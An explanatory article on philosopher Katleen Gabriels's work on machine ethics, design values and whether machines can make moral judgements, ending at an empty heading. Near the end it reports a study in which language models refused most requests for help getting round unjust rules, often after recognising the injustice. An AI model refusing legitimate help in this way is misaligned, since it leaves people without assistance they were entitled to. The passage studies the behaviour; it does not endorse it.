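# Katleen Gabriels on machine ethics and whether machines can learn morals

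## Gabriels, her book and the question it asks

Katleen Gabriels is a Belgian moral philosopher at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. She works in computer ethics, the study of moral questions about computers and the people who design, sell, regulate and use them. Her book *Conscientious AI: Machines Learning Morals* appeared in 2020, a year after the Dutch original, *Regels voor robots* ("Rules for robots").

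The English subtitle refers to a neighbouring field, machine ethics, which is the study of whether and how people can give machines the capacity to act or judge morally. An artificial moral agent is a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it acts. *Artificial Morality and Machine Ethics*, a handbook text from Cambridge University Press, divides the field into a narrow and a wide part. The narrow part covers which standards to put into such agents, whether fixed duties, the best overall consequences, or perhaps no principles at all, only case-by-case reasoning. The wide part, where most of Gabriels's questions belong, covers whether anyone should build these agents and which moral decisions should stay with people.

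### From Second Life to the lecture hall

Gabriels came to computers through Second Life, an online world where people move about and talk as avatars they design. It was popular while she was taking her master's degree in moral philosophy, and she wondered who people become there and what determines its norms, as she recalled in Observant's *My trap is that I find too many things interesting* (2021). She wrote her master's thesis on it and then a doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), which she completed in 2014. Her dissertation, *Who's afraid of virtuality?*, combined moral philosophy with an empirical study of how Second Life users treated one another, according to *Katleen Gabriels* on researchportal.be, a Belgian register of researchers.

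Second Life came with no morality of its own, but its users developed one. "We are fundamentally moral beings," Gabriels said in *Rules for robots*, a Maastricht University interview about her later book, and she traced the users' morality to reciprocity and to the wish to be loved and to excel. Her emphasis is slightly different in her writing on AI, where morals also come from a product's makers, who build them into it.

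Her postdoctoral research, from 2014 to 2017, dealt with the Internet of Things, the growing number of everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. She studied how constant connection affects moral relations between people, and in 2016 she published her first book for general readers, *Onlife*, on how digitalisation shapes daily life. In April 2017 she moved to Eindhoven University of Technology. In *Algorithms are neither neutral nor value-free*, an interview for the developers' site JAXenter, she told Feldman that all students there, as future engineers, had to take ethics courses, and that an important part of those courses was the idea that technology is not neutral.

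Gabriels has taught at Maastricht since 2019. She told Observant that she moved partly because Dutch universities gave technology ethics more room in their programmes than Flemish ones did. She directed the bachelor's programme Digital Society from 2020 to 2024 and became associate professor in 2024. Her staff profile, Maastricht University's *Katleen Gabriels*, lists two current projects, one on the moral underpinnings of the European Union's AI Act and the other on the smart devices people use to monitor young children and ageing parents. Besides her books, her work on AI and moral judgement includes a 2021 advisory report for the Dutch bioethics association and a 2023 paper with the philosopher Richard Volkman on AI as a moral mentor.

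### How the book came about

*Regels voor robots* began as a series of lectures. The VUB's engineering faculty awarded Gabriels the Willy Calewaert Chair for 2018–2019, a visiting lectureship that it organises with the Flemish humanist association demens.nu. She opened the series with *Waarom is technologie niet neutraal?* ("Why is technology not neutral?", 2018) on 22 November 2018, and the public could attend alongside the engineering students.

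The chair also required her to produce a publication in any form she liked. She chose a book, partly because the arrangement guaranteed an English translation, as she explained in Innovation Origins' *It's utopian to think that people can make infallible AI* (2019). She wrote out the lectures first, then broadened and deepened them. VUBPress, the university's publisher, released the Dutch edition in late 2019 and the English edition in 2020. Both are a little over 170 pages long.

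Engineers were the book's first audience, but Gabriels told the interviewer that she meant it for everyone, since almost every newspaper has a story about AI. The publisher's abstract of Gabriels's *Conscientious AI* (2020) also recommends it as an introductory textbook for undergraduates in ethics and technology, business ethics and digital society, which partly explains its breadth. In the second half of the interview, Innovation Origins' *No excuse for a sensor designer who ignores dark skin tones* (2019), she said she wanted to set out the state of the debate, show that parts of it are old, and separate what AI systems can already do from what they cannot do yet and what they may never be able to do.

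The book found readers outside the university. The day after the launch in Brussels, Gabriels discussed it on *De Afspraak*, a talk show on Belgian national television. According to SWIP-NL's *Online-uitreiking Hypatiaprijs 2020* (2020), the Dutch and Flemish branch of the Society for Women in Philosophy longlisted it among fifteen titles for its 2020 Hypatia Prize, then shortlisted it among five. The society awards the prize every two years to the best, most stimulating and most topical philosophy book by a woman. *Regels voor robots* was also longlisted for the Socrates Wisselbeker, the prize for the best philosophy book of the Netherlands and Flanders.

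Gabriels's book does not contain the rules that its Dutch title, read literally, promises. When her interviewer at Innovation Origins pointed this out, she answered that the book is a plea for rules but that no ready checklist exists, because moral rules depend on context. Programming a system with rules that give the right decision in every situation is "not going to work," she said. She argued that people are morally fallible and so could hardly make an infallible system. She offered the German code for self-driving cars as a better model of what rules for robots look like. It is long and complicated, and one of its rules, which she endorses, forbids a car to choose between people by their personal characteristics. Other rules in her book address the engineers who design AI. They are part of ethics by design, the practice of raising moral questions while a product is still being designed.

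The argument from fallibility is incomplete, because fallible people make calculators that do sums better than they can. But a calculator's answers can be checked against an agreed standard, which morality lacks. Gabriels added this step a few weeks later in Innovation Origins' column *Tomorrow is good* (2020). She wrote that there is no perfect moral blueprint from which to train a machine, and that philosophers have argued for centuries about which ethical theory is right.

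### Two questions, and two kinds of morals in machines

The abstract of *Conscientious AI* sets out two main questions. Which decisions should people delegate to machines, and which should they keep? And who do self-learning systems learn from?

Gabriels treats the first question as open and does not assume that people should always keep the decision. She told Feldman that algorithms already help to decide who meets whom on dating sites and who gets a job interview, and that they play a part in court cases. She welcomes some of this delegation. In another interview, Maastricht University's *Algorithm and Blues*, she mentioned the algorithms that help doctors in some Belgian hospitals to diagnose breast cancer, and predicted that the technology would one day be so accurate that not using it would be immoral.

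The second question arises because a learning system takes its behaviour from examples that people produced. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from the users who wrote to it and soon began posting abuse. Gabriels's own example, in the Maastricht University interview on the book, is a Google image search. Searching for "three white teenagers" once brought up pages of cheerful stock photographs, while "three black teenagers" brought up police mugshots. The pattern came from the pictures and captions that other people had put online, so no engineer needed to program it.

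Both questions concern morals in machines, but the phrase has two meanings, and much of what Gabriels says holds for only one of them. It can mean that a machine's makers put values into it, deliberately or not, or that the machine can itself judge what is right. Under the German rule about self-driving cars, for example, a car might never weigh a pedestrian's age because its programmers left age out of the calculation. That value belongs to the programmers and to the commission that wrote the rule. A car that worked out for itself why age should not count would be judging, though an onlooker might see no difference between the two cars.

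Showing that a machine reflects its makers' values does not show that it can make moral judgments. A search engine can reflect the assumptions of the people behind it whether or not any machine could weigh those assumptions. A machine that judged well would still be influenced by its makers, since somebody would have chosen what it learned from. Gabriels is much surer that machines reflect their makers' values than that they can make moral judgments. According to the abstract, "Every product made by humans is made with morality," and when Innovation Origins asked for her most important conclusion, she said it was perhaps that a design is not neutral. In the Innovation Origins column of February 2020, she regarded machines that judge as interesting thought experiments and, for the time being, not much more.

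In interviews, she sometimes shifts from the second sense back to the first. When Innovation Origins asked whether there are decisions that AI should never make, she said yes, then added that no programmer should be able to decide alone to make a system sort people by their personal characteristics. Her answer moved from the machine to the programmer, whom she usually considers first.

### Morals, ethics, and two ways of building AI

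Gabriels also distinguishes morals from ethics, although people often use the two words interchangeably. In *Algorithm and Blues*, she describes morals as the judgements about right and wrong that people make every day, and ethics as the systematic study of those judgements. Her example of morals is gossip. Someone who complains that a colleague behaved terribly shows, without needing a theory, that there are rules, that he knows them, and that breaking them matters. Such judgements are messy, and people interpret even "Thou shalt not kill" differently in a case of self-defence or for a soldier in uniform.

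By this distinction, a machine might learn morals without being capable of ethics. It could learn which acts people tend to condemn, much as a child learns the manners of a household, and still be unable to examine whether the condemnation is fair. The subtitle *Machines Learning Morals* refers only to the first of these abilities.

Whether a machine can do even that depends partly on how its makers build it. For decades programmers mostly wrote AI as explicit "if this, then that" instructions. In such rule-based AI, a person has to foresee each situation and decide what should happen in it. Anyone who can read the code can find the rule, but the system fails in situations that nobody foresaw. In her own classroom, Gabriels meets data scientists and designers who believe they can codify ethics in this way, as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions with a verdict at the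 end of each branch. She told Maastricht University that "it's extremely difficult".

In data-based AI, or machine learning, developers instead supply many examples and a program with many adjustable numerical settings. The program makes a guess about an example, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the settings slightly to improve the next guess. After enough rounds, the program can handle cases that were not among the examples. The rule it follows is spread across the settings and nobody has written it down, so even the developers may find it hard to say what the rule is. Deep learning, the variety that uses many-layered networks, has been around since the 1980s, as Gabriels noted in *Rules for robots*, but companies have only recently had enough data to train it well.

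Moving from rules to data changes when people make the moral choices. Instead of making them while writing rules, people make them when they select examples and decide what counts as a good answer. These choices are easier to overlook because they look like technical chores. In a second column, *Can we teach Artificial Intelligence to make moral judgements?*, published by Innovation Origins, Gabriels imagined feeding an algorithm millions of moral scenarios until it finds a pattern of right and wrong. She wrote that it might then develop something like intuition, though she disliked using that word for what is only calculation. It might also pick up a preference for whatever is popular. The trainers' definition of morality would determine the outcome.

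### Moor's four types of ethical machine

The American philosopher James Moor devised the scale that people in machine ethics most often use to rate a machine's morality. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), he places robots, which for him include software, on four levels.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose workings have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not, so almost any machine qualifies. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner be on time for appointments.

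Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine, for example, must pay out the right amount, and it checks the customer's balance and often limits daily withdrawals. Its designers turned their notions of theft and honesty into mechanisms, but the machine has no such notions itself. To the extent that the designers did this on purpose, this is the first of the two senses of morals in machines.

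The second sense begins with explicit ethical agents. Such a machine can identify what matters morally in a range of situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Moor says that it acts *from* ethics, whereas the cash machine only acts according to ethics. In 2009 he called the type futuristic and had no everyday example, so he imagined a system that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first. He also counted the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three built-in laws before they act, but he warned that the laws would not work as intended. A robot that may not let any human come to harm might have to roam the world preventing accidents, or block every risky plan its owner made.

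Full ethical agents, such as ordinary adult humans, make moral judgements and also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor thought machines of this type were unlikely in the foreseeable future, if possible at all, and advised his colleagues to aim for the explicit type. Similarly, according to the Dutch blurb of Gabriels's book, in Bibliotheek.nl's *Regels voor robots*, self-aware robots that act of their own free will are a long way off and may never come, but there are already real ethical problems.

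Moor and Gabriels both wrote before the present generation of AI. Moor thought that a large hand-written script was perhaps the best way to build an explicit agent, and mentioned trained neural networks as an alternative, which has since become the dominant approach. Gabriels said around the time of the Dutch edition that AI "struggles with language processing", which was fair then but no longer is. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, still finds Moor's scale a valuable baseline, but would add measures of a system's complexity, autonomy and predictability, because the scale alone does not show who is responsible when an adaptive system does harm. He puts most current applications, from self-driving cars to content filters, among the implicit agents, arguing that their good behaviour comes from hard-coded safety constraints rather than from weighing values. That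 seems right for a content filter, but less obviously right for a chatbot that, when a user asks whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair, sets honesty against kindness in its reply and gives reasons for its advice. Such a system at least appears to do what Moor's description of an explicit agent requires, and the dispute is about what produces that behaviour.

On Gabriels's question about delegation, Moor distinguishes whether a machine is competent to make a decision from whether it is appropriate to let it decide. A robot might correctly work out what someone ought to have for dinner, but the person could still have good reason to prefer choosing. In other cases, letting a machine decide might be appropriate. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the human relief effort was, in Moor's words, "dangerously incompetent", and he thought a machine might some day hand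 out aid more fairly.

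## How designers put values into technology

Gabriels claims that people make every product with morality, meaning only that anyone who designs something decides whose needs count, and that this decision stays in the product. A designer "doesn't just make functional choices, but moral choices as well," she told Innovation Origins. Designers can make these moral choices without thinking about morality, as they did in several of her examples.

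### The user the designer has in mind

One of those examples is a soap dispenser in a public toilet that gave soap to people with light skin but not to people with dark skin. Sensors of this kind usually detect a hand by the light it reflects, and dark skin reflects less, so the design team has to decide how much reflected light counts as a hand. If the team tests the sensor only on pale hands, it can easily choose a setting that excludes people with darker skin without noticing.

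The interviewer suggested that this was stupidity and had little to do with ethics, since nobody had done it on purpose. Gabriels agreed that it was unintentional but found this "a bit of a weak argument". She argued that everyone uses public toilets, and that designers who treat their own bodies as the norm are making a choice, even if they don't notice it. She compared the dispenser to crash-test dummies. She said engineers first modelled one on the average European woman only in 2014, although women have less muscle in the neck and upper body and so suffer whiplash more easily. When the interviewer objected that deliberate exclusion is worse, she accepted the distinction but said designers were still responsible.

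In effect, she accuses the designers of negligence, which depends on what they could reasonably have known. The charge is strong against the makers of the dispenser, because testing it on a few more hands would have exposed the fault. It is weaker when the harm appears only after millions of people have used a product for years.

Her story about Tony Fadell, a former Apple engineer, is closer to that second kind. Fadell noticed that his children were constantly checking their phones at dinner. Gabriels told Maastricht University that he then realised he and his colleagues, who were in their twenties, single and childless when they designed the products, had designed them for themselves and had never considered a family setting. The phone worked as well at the dinner table as in the office, so an afternoon of product testing would not have revealed the problem.

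### Data and the choices behind an algorithm

In machine learning, values also enter through the examples developers collect, as in the image search that paired black teenagers with mugshots. Gabriels gave Feldman another case, racist profiling by software that predicts crime. Such software typically learns from police records, which reflect where officers patrolled as well as where people broke the law. A heavily patrolled neighbourhood produces more records, so the software recommends even more patrols there.

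The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that even clean data would not make an algorithm neutral, because values also enter through choices in the design of a learning program. One reason is that many different rules fit the same examples, so something besides the examples has to favour one of them. The other is that any rule will sometimes be wrong, and somebody has to decide which mistakes are worse. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

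The breast cancer software that Gabriels welcomes illustrates Johnson's argument. If its makers set it to flag weaker signs of cancer, it will catch more tumours but also send more healthy women for needless biopsies. Scans can't determine the right balance between the two, so the makers have to choose it. Johnson's argument therefore supports Gabriels's claim better than the biased image search does, because biased data look like a fault that careful engineers could repair, whereas even careful engineers would have to make this choice.

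Users seldom see these choices. Gabriels complained to Feldman that too many people still think Google ranks its results by reliability. The company keeps its algorithms secret, and website owners adjust their pages to rank higher.

### Distraction by design

Designers also choose what a product should maximise. Facebook makes its money from advertising, so it earns more the longer people stay. Gabriels calls the features that follow from this "distraction by design". Notifications bring people back to the app, autoplay starts the next video before they have decided to watch it, and endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where they might have stopped. Gabriels answered "It's literally that" when her interviewer at Maastricht asked whether people in the industry really sit together working out how to steal attention.

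The same target affects what people see. Gabriels said in her other interview with Maastricht University that a platform that sells attention does best with incendiary and outrageous material. People have always fallen for it, she said, but companies can now spread it more widely and aim it more precisely.

Unlike the makers of the soap dispenser, who overlooked some of their users, the makers of attention-seeking apps have studied their users closely. In Gabriels's view, they target users' mental weaknesses, so thinking more about the user would not by itself make these apps better. She grants that users bear some responsibility, but they lack the designer's power to steer behaviour. Facebook also tracks people who do not use it, so people cannot escape it simply by staying away.

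Gabriels is less careful about the scale of the problem. In one interview she said that four in ten Americans used Facebook as a news source in 2016, and in the other that almost half used it *primarily* as a news medium. The first group includes people who only occasionally notice a headline there, so only the second figure would be evidence that Facebook had displaced newspapers and television.

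### Accuracy figures and emotion recognition

Gabriels thinks companies should have to publish how accurate their products are. She says that the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right to know how an AI system reaches a decision, but that companies often cannot or will not tell them. The right is narrower than her summary suggests, since it mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Publishing accuracy figures would be easier for companies, because they can count a system's mistakes without being able to explain them.

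A single accuracy figure can hide the failures that worry Gabriels. Suppose a dispenser works for every light-skinned hand and for no dark-skinned one. If nine out of ten hands in the test are light, its maker can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. To be useful, the figures would have to be broken down by group and checked by someone outside the company. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this. Makers of systems it classes as high-risk will have to state their accuracy in the instructions for use once those duties apply. For many of these systems, though not those used in policing or migration control, makers will also have to enter the instructions in a public EU database.

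Gabriels is harshest about emotion-recognition software, which infers what people feel from their faces, voices or other signals. Around 2020 she called a lot of what was on the market "basically untrustworthy bullshit". She had made the point in milder terms in a 2019 journal response to Agnieszka Landowska's paper on the software's lack of accuracy. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, the response is theoretical but refers to empirical studies, and it adds that "AI therapist" chatbots pose considerable further challenges for such software. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but this addresses only part of the criticism, because people also smile out of politeness, and a program that correctly identifies a smile can still be wrong about the feeling.

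Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason given in its preamble is the software's weak reliability. This is close to Gabriels's objection, and it would lose force if the software became reliable. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils, which better software would not change, since a pupil can hardly refuse a camera that the school has installed. The therapy chatbots that Gabriels raised in 2019 are mostly not covered by the ban, because people use them outside those two settings. A chatbot that guesses a mood from typed words alone also does not count as emotion recognition under the Act, whose definition requires biometric data such as a face or a voice.

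### Ethics before release

Gabriels does not expect any remedy to produce a flawless machine. In a lecture on machines and morals, she quoted Immanuel Kant's remark that nothing entirely straight can be made from the crooked wood that people are made of. She told Innovation Origins that infallible AI is a utopia, and she worries that less informed people will expect a system to choose better than they would. But she expects self-driving cars to prevent accidents that drunk or careless drivers now cause, so a fallible machine can still be an improvement. The practical task is to find foreseeable faults early, when they are easier to correct.

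In ethics by design, philosophers and designers examine a design together, each from their own expertise, to deal with problems such as privacy in advance. Gabriels's positive example is the Dutch coronavirus app, which warned people who had been near an infected user. Citizens and ethicists took part from the beginning, she said, and the process made the conflict between privacy and public health explicit. An app that records more about people's contacts can help health officials more, but it also gives its users less privacy. Nobody can calculate the right balance between the two without relying on values.

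The app is limited as evidence. Gabriels describes how the Dutch designed it but leaves open whether it did much to slow the virus. An ethicist would also find it easier to work with a health ministry, which sells no advertisements, than with Facebook.

Another difficulty is that a product is easiest to change before release, when its makers know least about how it will affect people. Fadell understood what phones did to family dinners only after he had a family. Gabriels wants people to consider the ethics of a technology "not just when technology reaches the market, but also beforehand", so ethics by design adds an earlier check without replacing the later one.

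More diverse design teams should improve the early check. Gabriels attributes the soap dispenser's fault partly to the team's lack of diversity and interdisciplinary thinking. A colleague with dark skin would probably have found it on the first day, and a colleague with teenagers might have asked about dinner. She wants the same diversity among policymakers.

Compulsory ethics courses would prepare engineers to ask such questions without a colleague's prompting. Gabriels taught these courses in Eindhoven, and she expects ethics to become a normal part of engineering, as it did in medicine. Ethicists can give students the concepts to recognise a trade-off and practice in thinking it through with others, but they do not supply the answers. "Don't come to us for the truth!" she said. For the same reason, she regretted that the Netherlands had given extra money to its technical universities,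 when the humanities are also crucial for AI.

In the book she also proposes that designers swear an oath modelled on the Hippocratic one, promising to do no harm and to serve human welfare. An oath could help an engineer object to a feature by appealing to a promise that her whole profession has made. But doctors who break their professional duties may also face a disciplinary board that can stop them from practising. If no similar body enforces the designers' oath, an engineer who may lose her job for keeping it risks very little by breaking it.

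### Commercial incentives, regulation and refusal

Oaths and courses target individual engineers, but companies make money from designs that distract people. An engineer who has taken an ethics course may understand what autoplay does to people and still report to a manager whose bonus depends on viewing time. Gabriels herself strengthens this objection, having told Innovation Origins that most designers work with great passion and commitment. If she is right, the main problem is not that engineers lack conscience, and trying to give them more of it will not solve much.

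Gabriels thinks regulation is needed too. She holds both the engineer and the client who orders a design responsible, and she thinks it is wrong to shift the whole burden to the user. A law can make a harmful feature unprofitable for every competitor at once, which no individual engineer can do.

Gabriels does not expect companies to do more than such laws require. In 2020 she said that Facebook by then had a financial incentive to fight fake news, but that its duty to shareholders led it to do so as cheaply as possible. When it banned accounts that spread the QAnon conspiracy theory, it also removed a Belgian satirical magazine by mistake and had to apologise. Gabriels doubted that technology would ever fix such mistakes. That prediction now looks wrong, since language models have become far better at recognising satire, though a company that saves money on checking will still make errors.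 She also worried that few lawmakers have a background in science or technology. They therefore depend on advisers, and people with products to sell can use the hype about AI to persuade them that little regulation is necessary.

Gabriels has also written about users' right to refuse technology, in an essay for the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium's report *AI als aanjager van verandering* ("AI as an agent of change") (Nowotny, Van Hoyweghen and Vandewalle, 2023). The essay opens with the Belgian grid operator Fluvius, which was about to take someone to court for the first time for refusing a smart electricity meter. Gabriels admits that she does not know the facts of the case, but she asks how far citizens with a valid reason, such as privacy, should have a right to say no.

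People can refuse a technology, in Gabriels's sense, without giving it up. Care workers use monitoring devices in ways the developers never planned, to give their patients more privacy. Artists can use Nightshade, a tool that adds noise to their images to spoil them as training material for AI. In 2011 Max Schrems, later a lawyer and privacy activist, asked Facebook for everything it stored about him and learned that it held more than 1,200 pages. Gabriels credits him with helping to change regulation.

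Gabriels compares a right to refuse some kinds of AI in public infrastructure to the right to strike or to turn down unsafe work, but leaves open what form it should take. Deciding the form is the hard part, because tools such as Nightshade suit people with time and technical skill, and a household that refuses a smart meter may push costs onto others on the same grid. Gabriels, van Lookeren Campagne and Verstrynge (2024) returned to the subject in a conference paper, *(Ref)using AI*.

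### Public commentary and current research

Gabriels told Feldman that a moral code for AI should come from an extensive public debate. She thought it a good sign that Google had an ethics board, but did not want companies or experts to decide on the code among themselves. She later said that academics had warned about privacy since the 1970s and 1980s, but that the public took notice only after Edward Snowden's revelations and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2020 she was spending most of her free time on outreach and wanted universities to give credit for it.

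Some of this work was for news media. On 16 July 2018 the Dutch news station BNR interviewed Gabriels about the ethics of AI and algorithms, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Expert contribution (radio interview)*. In 2020 she joined a round table at POLITICO's AI Summit. Maastricht University's *Media contributions* lists an article of 21 June 2023 in the Flemish newspaper *Het Laatste Nieuws*, on the ethics of AI-made portraits of four Flemish celebrities. She has also commented for *Wired* and *Vox*. Her columns for Innovation Origins cover topics including deepfakes, facial recognition, smart toilets, and why Mark Zuckerberg and Steve Jobs kept their children away from their own creations.

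In her interviews from 2017 to 2020 and her 2023 essay, Gabriels discusses harms that people already experience or can see coming. She gives no view there on superintelligence or the chance of an AI catastrophe, and her silence shouldn't be read as an opinion. The "robot apocalypse" in the title of one Maastricht interview is the journalist's joke. The introduction to the Flemish academy's report calls existential risk a distraction from present harms, but Van Hoyweghen wrote that introduction, not Gabriels.

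Her current research continues two of these themes. According to Maastricht University's *Katleen Gabriels (K.)*, her work on the AI Act is part of REMIT, a European project running from 2023 to 2027. Her own project on monitoring in families, *Moral Monitoring* (2025–2028), examines how technology and moral norms change together. She is also vice-chair of the independent advisory council of Smartschool, a digital platform for Flemish schools.

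A 2019 paper by Gabriels and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh was a forerunner of the monitoring project. They argued that people who track themselves usually track others as well, using examples from workplaces that measure their staff and wearable devices that people choose to use. In a family, the person who buys the device is often not the person being monitored. A baby cannot refuse a monitor, and a parent with dementia may not be able to, so someone else would have to exercise for them the right to refuse that Gabriels defended in 2023.

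## What a machine would need to make a moral judgement

A soap dispenser can embody its makers' values without judging anything. In a column for Innovation Origins on 1 May 2021, Gabriels asked what a machine would need to judge for itself. That year she also wrote *Siri, wat adviseer jij?* ("Siri, what do you advise?"), her advisory report for the Dutch bioethics association. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) developed the same argument further in *AI Moral Enhancement*.

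In *Vertrouwen in de geneeskunde en kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Trust in medicine and artificial intelligence"), Frank and Klincewicz cite the advisory report for the idea that AI could help doctors with moral dilemmas, such as when a doctor's duty to respect a patient's private information conflicts with her duty to act in the patient's interest. Gabriels also lectured under the report's title. According to VUB's *Siri, What's your advice?*, she started from AI's successes in medical decisions and asked how far AI could play a part in moral ones too.

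Gabriels first discusses intuition, then argument, and finally the choice of a moral theory and the data to go with it.

### Intuition

Gabriels wanted to know how people make moral judgements before asking whether a machine can, and she found no consensus. She relies mainly on the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people usually judge by intuition first and look for reasons afterwards. In one experiment, he told people about a brother and sister who have sex once. Both consent, and they use a condom as well as the pill, which rules out the obvious objections. Most people condemned the siblings at once and then searched for a reason. Many couldn't find one but kept to their verdict, a response Haidt called moral dumbfounding. With more time and a good argument, some came to accept what the siblings had done.

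Volkman and Gabriels use this experiment to ask whether a morally competent machine should approve of the siblings. If it tracked what people care about, perhaps it should be dumbfounded too. They reject rule-based AI from the start because people understand too little of their own moral thinking for an engineer to write it down as code.

They find learning from examples more promising. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned strategies for the board game Go by playing millions of games, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. During the match it made a move that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. The program had found moves that its makers had not programmed into it, and human players then tried them out. Gabriels had a similar idea for her algorithm, which would "play" through the moral scenarios it was given and learn from its errors.

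But AlphaGo could learn from its errors because the rules of Go settle who has won, whereas no such rules settle the story of the siblings. Volkman and Gabriels notice this difference, and their suggestion depends on people being able to tell the machine reliably when it has made a mistake.

### Argument

Intuition alone would not be enough, because Gabriels thinks anyone who calls an act wrong must be able to explain why. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the verdict is arbitrary or prejudiced. Suppose a system ranks patients for a scarce hospital bed and puts one woman last. If it gives her poor chance of recovery as the reason, a doctor can check that claim and whether the system treated other patients the same way, which the ranking alone would not allow. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) adds that a model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons is unreliable, especially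 in new or ambiguous situations.

Haidt's experiment makes this step harder than Gabriels acknowledges. If people often find their reasons after reaching a verdict, those reasons can hide a prejudice as easily as expose it. A language model can also write a fluent justification that had no part in producing its answer. Stated reasons are still useful, because people can test them against other cases. The doctor could change only the patient's name or postcode and see whether the ranking differs.

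In her column, Gabriels looked to law for progress. Researchers there were modelling legal arguments so that software could help lawyers assess them, and Dutch philosophers were studying whether an "argumentation machine" could recognise fallacies. She called this research "still in its infancy". It has continued since, and the programme for Utrecht University's March 2026 workshop, *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, includes a talk by Henry Prakken on how formal models from law can combine following rules, weighing considerations and judging case by case. But the largest advance in machine argument came from general language models, which learned to argue by training on ordinary text.

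### A theory and the data to go with it

A machine that argued well would still need moral premises to argue from. In the column, Gabriels says the right act is the one supported by the best reasons, giving equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. She adds that people disagree about which reasons are best. People also disagree about whether everyone's interests should get equal weight. A father who rescues his own child before two strangers gives his child's interests extra weight, and many moral theories allow him to. An engineer who built Gabriels's formula into a machine would be taking a side in that disagreement.

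A professional ethicist trained MedEthEx, an early system for medical ethics, on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she scored how strongly it satisfied or violated four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. She then marked the response she thought right. The program searched for a rule that explained all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out, MedEthEx could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it predicted what one ethicist would say.

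Language models do not have that technical limit, since they learn from text by millions of people who often disagree. Their developers still have to decide how the model should handle the disagreement. It could, for example, give the majority's view, or set out several views and decline to choose. Either choice is a moral decision about how to treat the people in the minority.

### Consistency, speed and obedience

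People who want moral help from machines often point out that machines are faster, more efficient and more consistent than people. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu make this case for their artificial moral advisor. Volkman and Gabriels ask whether these qualities always improve a judgement. They grant that speed matters in an emergency, sometimes more than accuracy. But they say that AI has often made biased decisions because people valued speed and efficiency too highly.

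They argue against consistency with the example of killing in self-defence, which breaks the rule "do not kill" but which both morality and the law treat differently from killing for money. A machine that applied the rule identically in both cases would be consistent but wrong. Gabriels had already used the example in ioplus' *Moral advice straight from the computer* (2020), where she called ethics "the grey area, the weighing up process".

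The example is a good objection to rigid rules but a weaker one to consistency. Someone who condemns every killing for money and excuses every killing in self-defence is consistent, because she treats like cases alike. But it is hard to know which cases are alike. An attacker may be a child, or the victim may have been able to run away, and a programmer who tried to list every such exception would never finish. Volkman and Gabriels seem to have this in mind when they object to being consistent in "an inflexible way".

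Their second example is Rosa Parks. In Alabama in 1955, the law required Black passengers to give up their seats to white passengers once the seats reserved for whites were full. Parks broke the law by refusing to give up her seat, and again by refusing to pay the fine. Volkman and Gabriels consider both acts justified. They add that anger and a sense of injustice drove the breakthroughs that followed, so emotions may be essential to moral progress. A machine that always complied with existing laws and norms could hinder that progress.

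Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat shows that disobeying a rule can be morally right. Her refusal was still consistent with the principle that a bus company should treat all its passengers alike. Her case also shows why the choice of data matters, because a system that had learned right and wrong from Alabama's newspapers and court rulings of the time might well have told her to stand up.

Researchers have since tested both points on language models. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind set up something close to the moral self-play that Gabriels had imagined. They drew 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that no act could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small language model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma, compared them in pairs, and earned a reward for those it judged best.

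Training made the model more consistent. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous cases, it changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. It also used "must" and "should" more often. But its moral judgement did not improve. In everyday quarrels, it sided with the narrator, whichever party that was, in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before. It chose the correct moral of a fable 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%. AlphaGo learned from real victories, whereas this model learned only from its own ratings of its arguments. The model is far smaller than the leading ones, so the experiment is better evidence about this training method than about what the best AI can do. It still supports Volkman and Gabriels' main point that a machine can become more consistent without becoming wiser.

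Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether language models would help people get round rules. With the help of a language model, they wrote 1,290 requests from imaginary people and sent them to 18 versions of current models. In most of the requests, the rule did not deserve obedience, for example because it was unjust or whoever imposed it had no right to. One concerned a journalist under an authoritarian censor. The models declined to give usable help with 75.4% of the requests involving such rules. Many of these requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models still declined 59.6% of those that did not.

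The models showed some ability to distinguish bad rules from fair ones. They discussed whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of the cases where it did not, and in only 4.5% of the comparison cases, where the rule was fair. The first figure is probably somewhat too high, since human reviewers found that the automated grader gave models too much credit. Even so, many models identified what was wrong with a rule and still declined to help. Greater willingness to help would not solve this by itself. Grok 4, the most helpful model, assisted with 58.0% of requests to get round bad rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to get round fair ones.

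Some of these refusals are defensible, because a chatbot cannot check a stranger's story and its developer may prefer it to be cautious. But the researchers kept only cases in which a moderate, impartial person would see the injustice immediately. Many white people in Alabama in 1955 would have defended the bus law, so Parks's case would have seemed harder to them than anything in this test. Gabriels's worry about compliant machines is therefore well supported, although the cause is different from the one her example suggests. The models often recognised the injustice, and the researchers attribute the refusals to safety training, which developers design.

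### What Gabriels expected AI to be able to do

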